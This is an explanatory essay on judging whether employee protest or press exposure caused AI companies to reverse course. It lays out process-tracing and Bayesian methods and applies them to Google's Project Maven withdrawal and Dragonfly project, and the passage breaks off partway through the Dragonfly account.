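# When AI companies reverse course after employee protest or press exposure

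## How can we tell whether pressure caused a company to change course?

AI companies have several times dropped a contract, product or internal policy after employees objected to it or journalists exposed it. The best-known cases involve Google and OpenAI. Google withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage, and by 2019 it had ended Dragonfly, its project for a censored search engine in China. OpenAI stopped threatening the equity of departing staff in 2024. But in 2026 Google refused to yield to protest over a Pentagon contract.

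In a *reversal*, a company abandons a contract, product or policy that it had adopted, announced or defended, as Google did with Maven. In a *partial concession*, a company meets some of its critics' demands while continuing the disputed activity, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it amended its Pentagon contract but kept it. Companies have an obvious interest in presenting partial concessions as reversals, so the distinction needs checking in each case.

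*Employee protest* means collective objection by staff, through petitions, refusal of work, public letters, walkouts or resignations. An example is the Google employees' petition against Maven. *Press exposure* is the publication of facts or documents the company had not disclosed, as when the news site The Intercept revealed Dragonfly in August 2018.

*Attribution* is a judgement of how far a given pressure caused a given change. It is difficult partly because it depends on a *counterfactual*, meaning what the company would have done without the pressure, and nobody observes that directly.

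### Why "protest, then change" proves little

A company may have planned to change course anyway. Contracts expire, products fall short of expectations, and executives lose interest in projects for reasons they never explain to staff. If a petition circulates in the same month, the petitioners will believe they caused the change, and management may be happy to let them believe it.

A common cause can also produce both the protest and the change. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, observes that sales of mittens and snow blowers rise and fall together in the northern United States because of winter, although neither causes the other. For an AI company, the common cause might be a news report that its software has hurt people. Within a week, the report could prompt a staff petition, a letter from senators and anxious calls from customers. If the company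 then changes course, the petition could look like the cause because it was the most visible of the three.

An outcome is *overdetermined* when several pressures coincide and any one of them might have been enough to cause it. Suppose engineers threaten to quit over a contract while the company's lawyers separately warn that it invites a ruinous lawsuit, and either would have been enough to make the company withdraw. A simple counterfactual test would wrongly rule out both as causes, because removing either one would not have changed the outcome. It makes more sense to ask what each pressure contributed, that is, whether it made the change come sooner, go further or take a more binding form. Professional campaign evaluators face the same problem. *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2016) sets out a way to test a "contribution claim", a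 claim about how much a particular intervention helped to bring about an outcome.

As Van Evera points out, every prediction about how events would have gone otherwise rests on some theory, even if the person making it hasn't noticed. Anyone who claims that Google would have kept a contract if employees hadn't protested is assuming something about how Google weighs revenue against the goodwill of its engineers. It is better to state that assumption so that others can dispute it.

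### What to look for

Political scientists can test a causal claim about a single case through *process tracing*, which means checking the claim against the detailed sequence of events and documents. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. Careful description comes first, because explaining a sequence requires knowing the situation at each step. Mahoney divides the task into three parts, which are establishing that the supposed cause happened, that the outcome came after it, and that the cause produced the outcome. In company cases, journalists usually settle the first two, and most of the argument is over the third.

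Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If protest caused a withdrawal, executives should have decided to withdraw after they learned of the protest or began to fear one. Companies sometimes yield to a threat. Baron (2003) describes how Coca-Cola, the target of a Greenpeace campaign over HFCs (a family of refrigerant gases), announced, while international media attention was still only a threat, that it would stop using them by the 2004 Athens Olympics. The relevant date is when executives made the decision, which can be weeks before they announced it.

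Executives' own words are also evidence. Van Evera argues that if an explanation is right, the people involved should speak and act as it predicts. If commercial rivalry causes wars, for example, leaders who choose war should give commercial reasons for it. Likewise, executives who gave in to their staff should have been discussing their staff when they made the decision. Their later public statements are weaker evidence, because they have a motive to tell employees that management listened and to tell investors and government customers that the company cannot be pushed around. Private messages from before the decision are less likely to be shaped by these motives, which is why leaked documents matter so much in these cases, though whoever leaked them chose which ones to leak.

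### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Van Evera sorts evidence by how much it can prove, using two properties of the prediction being tested. A prediction is *certain* if it must come true whenever the explanation is correct, and *unique* if it does not follow from any rival explanation.

A *hoop test* checks a prediction that must hold if an explanation is true but could also hold if it is false. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the killing. Being elsewhere proves the suspect innocent, but many innocent people were also in the state that day. For a corporate reversal, the matching question is whether the decision-makers knew about the protest, or expected it, before they decided. If they did not, the protest could not have moved them. Evidence that they did only slightly supports the claim that it moved them, because executives ignore plenty of protests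 they know about.

A *smoking-gun test* uses a prediction that is unique to one explanation but not certain to come true even if that explanation is right. A suspect found holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost surely guilty, but many guilty people are never found that way. For a company, the equivalent would be a memo from before the announcement in which the chief executive writes that the contract is profitable and lawful, that the company had meant to renew it, and that it will now let the contract go because engineers are resigning. Few other explanations could account for such a memo, but failing to find one would count only slightly against the claim that protest caused the change.

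How much a lack of records should count against a claim is open to argument. Some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start the war with Spain in 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. Others reply that there is no record of a conspiracy in any diary, letter or archive, and the believers answer that good conspirators leave no records. Van Evera uses this dispute to show that the two sides agree about the evidence but disagree about how likely a conspiracy was to leave a trace. The same problem arises with companies, because executives who expect leaks or lawsuits keep sensitive reasoning out of their email. Emails that don't mention pressure are therefore weak evidence that it played no part in a decision.

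Evidence that seems conclusive can also turn out to be weak. In the 1960s historians uncovered a December 1912 meeting at which Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military chiefs discussed war, and some took it as proof that Germany's leaders had plotted one. Critics replied that the Kaiser often vented and said things he didn't mean. An executive who angrily tells a colleague that "the activists have killed this deal" might be venting too.

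Van Evera adds two kinds of test. *Doubly decisive* tests settle the question either way, like a bank's security film that shows the robbers' faces, but they are rare. *Straws in the wind* can't settle it alone, and he concedes that they are what researchers usually have. How to classify a clue depends on background assumptions. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a timid man is suspected of a savage killing. A reader who thinks timid people never commit such crimes will treat his manner as a failed hoop test and rule him out, while one who thinks they seldom do will only consider him somewhat less likely to be guilty.

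### A worked example

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the labels altogether. Support for a claim is always a matter of degree, they argue, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, already measures the degree. In its odds form the rule is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

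The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company has withdrawn from a contract after a staff protest, and an observer starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the protest caused the withdrawal. An executive then tells staff that the backlash was the reason. The observer judges that the executive would be 70% likely to say this if the protest caused the withdrawal and 20% likely if it did not. Dividing 0.70 by 0.20 gives 3.5, so the odds become 3.5 to 1, a probability of about 78%.

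Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as the fact that "source S stated X", and then asking how likely that source would have been to make the statement in each possible world. If the contract was about to lapse anyway, the executive could still falsely credit the staff to win goodwill, so the probability of the statement is 20% rather than close to zero. If the executive really did give in, the probability is 70% rather than 100%, because the executive might prefer to hide it for fear of encouraging the next petition.

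Suppose a second executive tells staff the same thing a week later. This adds little evidence, because colleagues share talking points and the second executive would probably repeat the claim whether or not it was true. If the chance of repeating it is 90% when it is true and 75% when it isn't, the ratio is only 1.2, and the odds rise from 3.5 to 1 to 4.2 to 1, or about 81%. Multiplying by 3.5 again would wrongly treat the two statements as independent and give odds of 12.25 to 1, or about 92%. Fairfield and Charman make the same point about an informant whose story matches an old newspaper article, since the informant may have read the article.

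The starting odds also matter. Someone who initially thought other reasons were three times as likely as pressure would be only 54% confident that pressure caused the change after hearing the first executive. Fairfield and Charman suggest either starting from equal odds, to avoid favouring any explanation, or reporting only the ratio and letting readers apply their own starting odds.

A ratio of 3.5 is modest. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, by analogy with sound, taking ten times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio. The executive's frank-sounding remark at a staff meeting comes to about 5.4 decibels, which is noticeable but far below the roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, at which they would call evidence decisive.

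The claim that protest caused a reversal can be false in many ways, and the evidence may fit some of them much better than others. If suspect A's glove turns up at a murder scene, it is strong evidence against A when the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but weak evidence when the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. So it helps to list the other possible causes of the reversal (the contract was losing money, a regulator had called, the lawyers were worried) and to compare the protest with each of them.

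Those rival explanations will often be true together. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, and that the same evidence can support different, even contradictory, conclusions once researchers stop assuming that only one explanation can be true. Collier accepted the point in a 2019 addendum to the 2011 article. Fairfield and Charman would instead turn the mixtures into mutually exclusive options: mostly protest, protest and money about equally, or mostly money. This keeps the arithmetic valid but requires a definition of "mostly", which Fairfield and Charman admit can be hard to give. They also warn that any numbers in such work are partly arbitrary. The exercise is mainly useful for showing people exactly where they disagree.

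### Exit, voice and the price of holding out

Pressure moves a company by harming it, or by threatening to. The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways a dissatisfied member of an organisation can respond: *exit*, or leaving, and *voice*, or objecting from within. His 1970 book assumed that voice takes time and effort, while exit generally takes neither. His later reflections, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman 1980), revised this. Where the public interest is at stake, some people come to feel that taking part is a reward in itself. Customers stop buying a food product when it tastes worse, but they complain when it endangers health. On that reasoning, a dispute over weapons or censorship should produce more petitions than one over canteen food.

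Management also learns far more from voice (complaining) than from exit (leaving). Hirschman contrasts the rich detail of a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". This difference affects attribution because a petition leaves a dated list of demands to compare with the outcome, while a quiet resignation leaves almost nothing. A public resignation letter combines exit and voice.

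Pressure can hurt a company in four main ways. Staff can quit, refuse work or warn off recruits. Customers can leave. Werner, in *Public Forces and Private Politics in American Big Business*, cites a 2004 survey for Wal-Mart which found that 2 to 8 percent of the retailer's consumers had stopped shopping there. The company can also face legal action, and Werner counts union-backed lawsuits by employees among the pressures that led Wal-Mart to change some of its labour, health care and environmental practices. Politicians can hold hearings, open investigations or withhold government business. A newspaper cannot fine a company, so press exposure mostly works by alarming people who can hurt the company in one of these ways.

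Giving in to pressure also has a cost. Joseph Luders, a political scientist who studied the American civil rights movement, argues that the relative size of the two main costs a movement imposes on its target generally predicts how the target responds. Turner and De Fazio describe these as the costs of disruption and of concession, as the target perceives them, and note that third parties such as countermovements and the media affect both.

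When a company gives up something of little value to it, it is more plausible both that a modest protest was enough and that the company would have changed course anyway. When it gives up something valuable, rival explanations must account for a larger sacrifice. Failed protests are also hard to interpret. Van Evera warns that a sound theory can fail a test when a strong opposing force masks its effect, so a protest that doesn't stop a very lucrative contract may still have put pressure on the company.

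All of this comes down to five questions for any case:

1. What did the critics demand? The answer should come from what they wrote at the time, because people tend to remember demanding whatever they got.
2. What did the company concede? A promise to review a contract, an amendment and a cancellation are different things, and press releases blur them.
3. What did the concession cost, in revenue, in relations with governments, or in plans that the company had to abandon?
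4. Who else was pushing, and which way? Regulators, rivals and customers may have wanted the same change, or may have been pulling against it.
5. Did the change last? A company can drop a contract and sign a similar one when attention has moved on. That wouldn't show that the protest failed at the time, only that its effect wore off.

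## Why did Google give up Project Maven?

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017, defended it to staff through the spring of 2018, and announced on 1 June that it would not renew the contract. Employee protest was probably the main cause. But the protesters got less than they asked for, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies.

### What was Google building?

The US Defense Department started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that would pick out and label objects in the footage. Google's role became public in March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. They reported that Maven's first goal was to detect objects in up to 38 categories, and that the military could use the system to track individuals as they came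 and went.

A Google spokesperson told them that the company was supplying TensorFlow APIs, which give programmers access to Google's freely published machine-learning software. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

This description left a lot out. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) drew on an internal timeline that recorded Google engineers continually improving the product with the military, including its user interface. In October 2017, a Google team visited an air force base to meet the analysts who would use the software.

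Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, had hopes that went further. He wanted Google to build a kind of Google Earth for war, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of the project and spoke to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Cukor had first approached Google's leading AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success. Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, was looking for customers and took the work. Manson says in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI to help target people and objects. The employees who feared that labelling footage would lead to targeting were therefore right about the programme's aims, whether or not Google's executives knew of them.

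### The contract and the money

Google was a subcontractor. Fang (2018) reported in *Google is quietly providing AI technology for drone strike targeting project* that the Pentagon's contract ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia, and that this arrangement hid Google's part from the public. In September 2017, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, reassured colleagues that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent.

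Executives were already worried about publicity. In an email quoted by SiliconANGLE, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, wanted to present the deal as ordinary cloud computing and "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She feared that journalists would portray Google as secretly building AI weapons. Black warned that the news would get out eventually and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but Google never did. Kate Conger, one of the two Gizmodo reporters, said in PBS News Hour's *Amid pressure from employees, Google drops Pentagon's Project Maven account* that the executives had discussed public perception at length and the ethics of the decision much less.

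Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, later told staff that the deal was worth only $9 million. In Black's email, the total was $25 million to $30 million, including $15 million for Google over 18 months. Black added that, as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, but it could also refer to the budget for the whole programme. In that case, if Google kept the same share as in the first contract, it would have received $125 million to $150 million a year. Even $125 million is more than twelve times what Google would have received per year from the original deal.

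Maven could also have helped Google win more government work. Black called it "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently referring to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification because of Maven, which Black thought "priceless".

### Three months of protest

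Several senior engineers took their objections to management before most of the company had heard of Maven, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article that drew on interviews with 32 current and former employees. Word spread through the company in late February 2018, after an employee wrote an unsanctioned post about the project on Google's internal social network. Gizmodo and The Intercept reported on it on 6 March.

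At a company-wide meeting that month, an employee said she had left a job at the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, answered that being able to ask the question there gave her a powerful voice. Organisers were not satisfied, and they made sure that someone asked about Maven at every weekly meeting, counted the people who quit over it, and handed out stickers. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI.

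Employees also wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to pull the company out of Maven and adopt a policy that it would never "build warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,100 signatures in April, when someone leaked it to the press and The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. By June it had more than 4,000, about 5 percent of full-time staff, and Kowitt put the eventual total at nearly 5,000.

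Greene made some concessions at a town hall in April. She said that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, and that she was sorry it had signed the Maven contract without them (Fortune, 2018, citing the trade publication Defense One). The pause did not affect the existing contract.

In mid-May about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare, and others to executives who no longer seemed to listen. One realised that they could not in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, a worrying sign for a company competing for scarce engineers.

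Outside academics joined the protest in May with an open letter asking Google to end its work on Maven and support a treaty against autonomous weapons. Lilly Irani, who co-wrote the letter, had once worked at Google. More than 90 academics had signed when it came out, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and The Intercept counted more than 700 signers by 1 June.

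Gizmodo reported in mid-May that Google was still defending Maven and was one of the lead contenders for JEDI. At the end of the month, The New York Times and The Intercept published extracts from the executives' emails, which showed staff that Greene's figure of $9 million was wrong. Greene announced the end of the contract on the morning of 1 June, the day after The Intercept's article came out.

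### The engineers who would not do the work

A smaller protest had begun earlier in the year. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), a group of influential software engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates a customer's computers from others on a network. Colleagues called them the Group of Nine. National security agencies like to keep their data on separate hardware, so Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. Amazon and Microsoft could already offer it.

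The group got a quick response. One source told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the feature would be postponed. Another said the group had managed to reduce the feature's scope.

A petition shows management what staff think, but refusing to work also withholds labor the company needs. That is probably why nine people could delay a product when about 4,000 signatures had not ended a contract by the middle of May. Their leverage was limited, though. Bloomberg noted that the feature was not very difficult to build, so Google could have assigned other engineers to it, and it was unclear whether the company had dropped the feature or still planned to build it. The nine may have mattered more as an example to others. Bloomberg's four sources, all current or former employees, described the boycott as a catalyst for the larger protests. But they spoke anonymously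 after the protesters had won, and people tend to remember the start of a successful campaign as more decisive than it was.

### What did Google concede?

Greene told a weekly meeting of the cloud division that the contract would run out in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Accounts of the meeting differ on what else she promised. The Intercept's sources said that Google had not committed to giving up other military AI contracts. But one of the organisers emailed the petition's signers that afternoon to say that Google would "not pursue similar DoD contracts". Bergen (2018) quoted the email in *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* and pointed out that Google now had to decide what "similar" meant.

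Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June. There were seven general commitments, among them that the company's AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias and be accountable to people. Google also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, which Digital Trends summarised:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose purpose is to injure people
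- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies that contravene international law and human rights

Google qualified several of these commitments. It could still proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

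These rules might not have kept Google out of Maven in the first place. Google had always maintained that the software was non-offensive, and labelling a vehicle in a video is different from firing at it. On the same day, Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, wrote that the company would fulfil its remaining Maven obligations in a way "consistent with our AI principles". This suggests that Google thought at least some of the work was acceptable under its new rules.

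Greene also refused to cancel early, because "Google Cloud honors its contracts". The employees had demanded immediate cancellation and a ban on all warfare technology. Google instead let the contract run for another nine months and adopted a narrower ban on weapons. This was a slow reversal on Maven and a partial concession on Google's military work as a whole.

### How much of this did the protest cause?

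Executives knew about the protest before they decided, so the claim that it influenced them passes that hoop test. Greene's remarks to staff on 1 June are better evidence. According to Gizmodo's three sources, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken on the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) gave the same reasons, but it repeated the account of three people at the same meeting, so it is hardly independent evidence.

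Greene was speaking to angry employees and had a reason to flatter them. But an executive who wanted to discourage another petition would have avoided saying that this one had worked. At the same meeting she said "We've always said this was an 18-month contract", suggesting that it was just ending on schedule. That is hard to reconcile with the emails, which show that the sales team expected the work to grow many times over. Greene's promise in April to sign nothing further without principles would also have been pointless if nobody had more work in mind.

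Pichai gave a different account. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a conference later that year, explaining that he had listened to the people who were building AI. By then staff were also protesting against Dragonfly, so he had good reason to play down the power of petitions, but he may have been telling the truth. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that many of Google's top AI researchers worried that Maven was a first step towards advanced weapons. Jeff Dean, the company's AI chief, had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons but was content to sell the military services such as Gmail, Bergen reported. The AI Principles were much closer to Dean's position than to the petition's. So pressure from a small number of researchers whom Google could not easily replace may have counted for more than pressure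 from the thousands of employees who signed.

The contract was worth $15 million, which was very little to Google and must have made it easier to give up. But Google fought to keep it for twelve weeks, because cloud executives saw it as leverage for bigger defence deals. The protest damaged that prospect. In April a senior defence official had described the ambivalence inside Google as "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. If the main point of Maven was to impress the Pentagon, Google had less to gain from keeping it while employees were publicly quitting over it. The small sum explains why the protest was enough to make Google give up the contract, but explains little on its own.

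The case that publicity alone made Google give up the project is stronger, because executives were certainly thinking about press coverage. Li had predicted trouble from the media before the public knew about the project, and Google announced its decision one day after The Intercept's article about the emails. A week later, on 8 June, Greene admitted to staff that the $9 million figure was wrong. She wrote that she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle".

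The first wave of publicity, in March, did not make Google withdraw. Between March and June, more employees signed the protest letter, some resigned, academics wrote a letter of their own, and more information leaked. Much of the coverage was about the revolt itself, and journalists relied on employees to talk to them. Without the staff, the story would have been about a Pentagon subcontract, and probably much shorter. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) quotes a passage from the academics' letter saying that Microsoft and Amazon already had similar contracts. Both companies went on to work on Maven. The comparison with Google is rough, because neither company had drawn nearly as much coverage over the project.

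Employee protest was the main cause, because it is the only pressure that grew throughout the three months and that Greene, Pichai and the reporters all acknowledged in some form. Press exposure strengthened the protest and probably influenced the timing of Google's decision. The leaked emails were written in September 2017, so they show what executives wanted from Maven but not why they later gave it up.

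### Did the protest also cost Google the JEDI contract?

On 8 October 2018, days before bids were due, Google announced that it would not compete for JEDI. Google said it "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI principles" and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have (The Spokesman-Review, *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*, 2018).

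A spokesman also said Google would have bid for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had opened it to several vendors, according to the Bloomberg report quoted by pbokelly (2018) in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition*. This is in tension with the first reason, because it implies that the company's principles ruled out at most part of JEDI. Google was also still interested in the Pentagon as a customer, since Pichai had secretly visited in late September to smooth the relationship, as Data Center Dynamics reported.

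Google would probably have lost the bid anyway. Bergen called Google a long shot even before the protests, because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that large agencies use. It held only a "Moderate" security certificate, while Amazon and Microsoft had the "High" one needed for sensitive data. A company in that position gives up little by withdrawing, and it may as well give ethics as the reason.

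The two stated reasons are connected, however. Employees had pushed Google into publishing the principles, and the Group of Nine had delayed a feature that Google needed to catch up on certification. Google was already behind before the group refused, so the refusal can't have caused the whole gap. The protest contributed to Google's withdrawal from JEDI, but the missing certificates and the single-vendor rule might well have been enough without it.

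### What happened to Maven without Google?

Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended, and the military used its algorithms in Afghanistan. In a 2019 email obtained by The Intercept, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over and would run some of the work on Google's standard cloud service. He said Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

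According to Kraus, Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. Palantir, a data analytics company whose Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, benefited most. Manson told Hendrix that when Google decided to leave, Cukor contacted Palantir and flew out to ask it to build the display he had once wanted from Google. After about six months of competition with other firms, Palantir had a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence feeds and helps officers choose targets.

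Every branch of the US military now uses Maven. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that large language models had then raised it to five thousand. In the war on Iran in 2026, American forces hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command said it was using AI tools but did not name them, and Manson reported that the Maven Smart System was among them. She cautioned that the pace of the strikes was not necessarily due to AI.

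Google's employees had asked their company to stay out of "the business of war", and for some years they largely succeeded, but Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 and signed a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Stopping Maven would have required the other suppliers to refuse as well. In April 2018 the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of industry activists, petitioned companies including Amazon and IBM to turn down Pentagon work, but the Pentagon still found willing suppliers.

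The protest may have slowed Maven down. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have been alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone feeds. Maven played no part in that strike. The claim holds only if Google would have delivered better software in time and the people ordering the strike would have heeded it. Early versions of Maven were wrong in more than half of their detections. Some delay is plausible, since Cukor lost the supplier he had most wanted and had to start again on the display. It is much harder to establish how long the delay lasted and whether it led to more deaths or fewer.

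## What ended Google's Dragonfly project?

Two months after Google said it would let its Maven contract lapse, The Intercept's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018) exposed another secret project, a Chinese search engine code-named Dragonfly. Google moved engineers off it at the end of 2018, and in July 2019 an executive told the US Senate that the company had terminated it. Employees often get the credit, and they probably did help. Harding (2019), in *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*, wrote that staff and public opinion had no doubt strongly nudged Google into the decision. But press exposure did more than the petitions, a privacy team took away data that the engineers needed, and the Chinese government might never have allowed a launch anyway.

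### The product and the secrecy around it

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew, citing censorship and attempts to hack activists' Gmail accounts. In 2016 a few executives, including Pichai, began to discuss going back. Engineers started on a prototype early in 2017.

The prototype was a phone app that showed no results for blacklisted queries and, for other searches, removed links to websites that China blocks. The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018) reported on a letter to US senators from Jack Poulson, a scientist who had just left Google. Poulson wrote that the blacklist included "human rights" and the Mandarin terms for "student protest" and "Nobel prize". He also wrote that a Chinese partner company would be able to look up a user's searches by phone number. The partner's data centres would probably have been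 in Beijing or Shanghai, so the authorities could easily have obtained the same records.

Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at Google, got the job of writing Dragonfly's privacy review at the start of the project, in January 2017. He warned the executives running it that Chinese users could be interrogated or detained for what they searched. Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality. When briefed on what the privacy and security teams planned to check, such as whether the system would be safe from state hackers, Beaumont answered, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Zunger gave his account in The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, and three people still at Google corroborated it anonymously.

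Zunger and his colleagues wrote their report regardless. They concluded that the Chinese government would expect Google to serve its policing and surveillance system, and that the company would find it hard or impossible to resist official requests or even tell users about them. Zunger planned to present this to Pichai and other leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. It took place in late June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security team. He left that year for a start-up, and said that without the job offer he would probably have resigned in protest.

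Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly. Managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues outside the project. One employee said the leaders' biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow them down, so they took staff resistance seriously before there was any. Two sources said leaders often avoided taking notes at high-level meetings, so the lack of a memo explaining why Google stopped is very weak evidence about its reasons.

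### From the leak to Congress

Two days after The Intercept published its first story on 1 August 2018, six senators from both parties wrote to Pichai. They called the plan "deeply troubling" and asked, among other things, whether Google would give the Chinese authorities individual users' search histories (Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Raise Concerns about Google’s Reported Plan*, 2018). Pichai replied on 31 August that Google was "thoughtfully considering a variety of options", according to the South China Morning Post's *Google tells US lawmakers it is weighing options on controversial China services*. He did not answer the senators' specific questions, as The Intercept (2018) pointed out.

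About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter to management in mid-August. They complained that they lacked the information to make "ethically-informed decisions" about their work, and asked for "more transparency, a seat at the table", Gizmodo reported. They also wanted an ombudsperson to assess the ethical issues. These demands were mostly about how Google made such decisions, not about cancelling Dragonfly. The letter eventually gathered more than 1,700 signatures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company’s secretive China search project*.

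Pichai told the whole company on 16 August that Dragonfly had been "in an exploration stage for quite a while now" and that Google was not close to launching. The Intercept's *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018) disputed this account, saying that Google had already shown several prototypes to Chinese officials. Brin, who had pushed for the withdrawal from China in 2010, said he had known nothing about the project until the press exposed it.

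Poulson had raised concerns with his managers early that month, and his last day was 31 August. He had not worked on Dragonfly, though he thought his research on search accuracy might have been used in it. Some colleagues urged him to wait, because Google might still drop the plan. He told The Intercept (2018) that waiting would leave him no chance of changing the decision, "whereas if I resign beforehand, then there's some chance of impact". He believed that about five people had resigned over the project. In Hirschman's terms, exit strengthened his voice, because he could now write to Congress. His letter reached senators just before Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, testified on 26 September. Enright confirmed that Dragonfly existed but would not describe it.

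Human rights groups began campaigning against Dragonfly in August, when 14 of them sent Pichai a joint letter. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter Urges Google Not to Capitulate on Human Rights* (2018), they called the project "an alarming capitulation". In early October, Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end it immediately. Amnesty held protests around the world on 27 November.

The same day, some Google staff publicly asked the company to cancel Dragonfly, this time signing their real names. Google employees (2018) objected to "technologies that aid the powerful in oppressing the vulnerable, wherever they may be". Twelve people had signed by early morning and nearly 200 by the afternoon, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Workers Openly Ask Bosses To Cancel The Company’s Secret, Censored Search*. ITPro's *Google’s secret Project Dragonfly finally 'terminated'* gives two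 later totals, 346 and 743. Even the higher figure is under 1 percent of Google's workforce and less than a fifth of the number who signed the Maven petition. But signing a public letter under one's own name is riskier, so the smaller number doesn't show that staff cared less.

Pichai testified to the House Judiciary Committee on 11 December. He said repeatedly that Google had no plans to launch a search service in China, but declined to promise that it never would. He admitted that "at one point, we had over 100 people on it". Sources who had worked on Dragonfly told The Intercept (2018) that the number was closer to 300.

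### How the privacy team cut off the data

Google's search engine was blocked in China, so the company knew little about what people there searched for. But it owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that it had bought in 2008 and that China did not block. The site sends search queries to Baidu, China's most popular search engine. The Intercept's *Inside Google’s Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018) reported on 8 August that Google appeared to store the queries before passing them on, and that Dragonfly's engineers were using them.

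The engineers took sample queries from 265.com and looked at which websites Google would show for them. They then used a tool called BeaconTower to check whether China's internet filter, the Great Firewall, blocked those websites. From the results they compiled a list of thousands of banned sites, including Wikipedia and the BBC, and built it into Dragonfly so that it would remove links to those sites from its search results. They also used the queries to learn what people in mainland China usually searched for, which helped them make the results more accurate.

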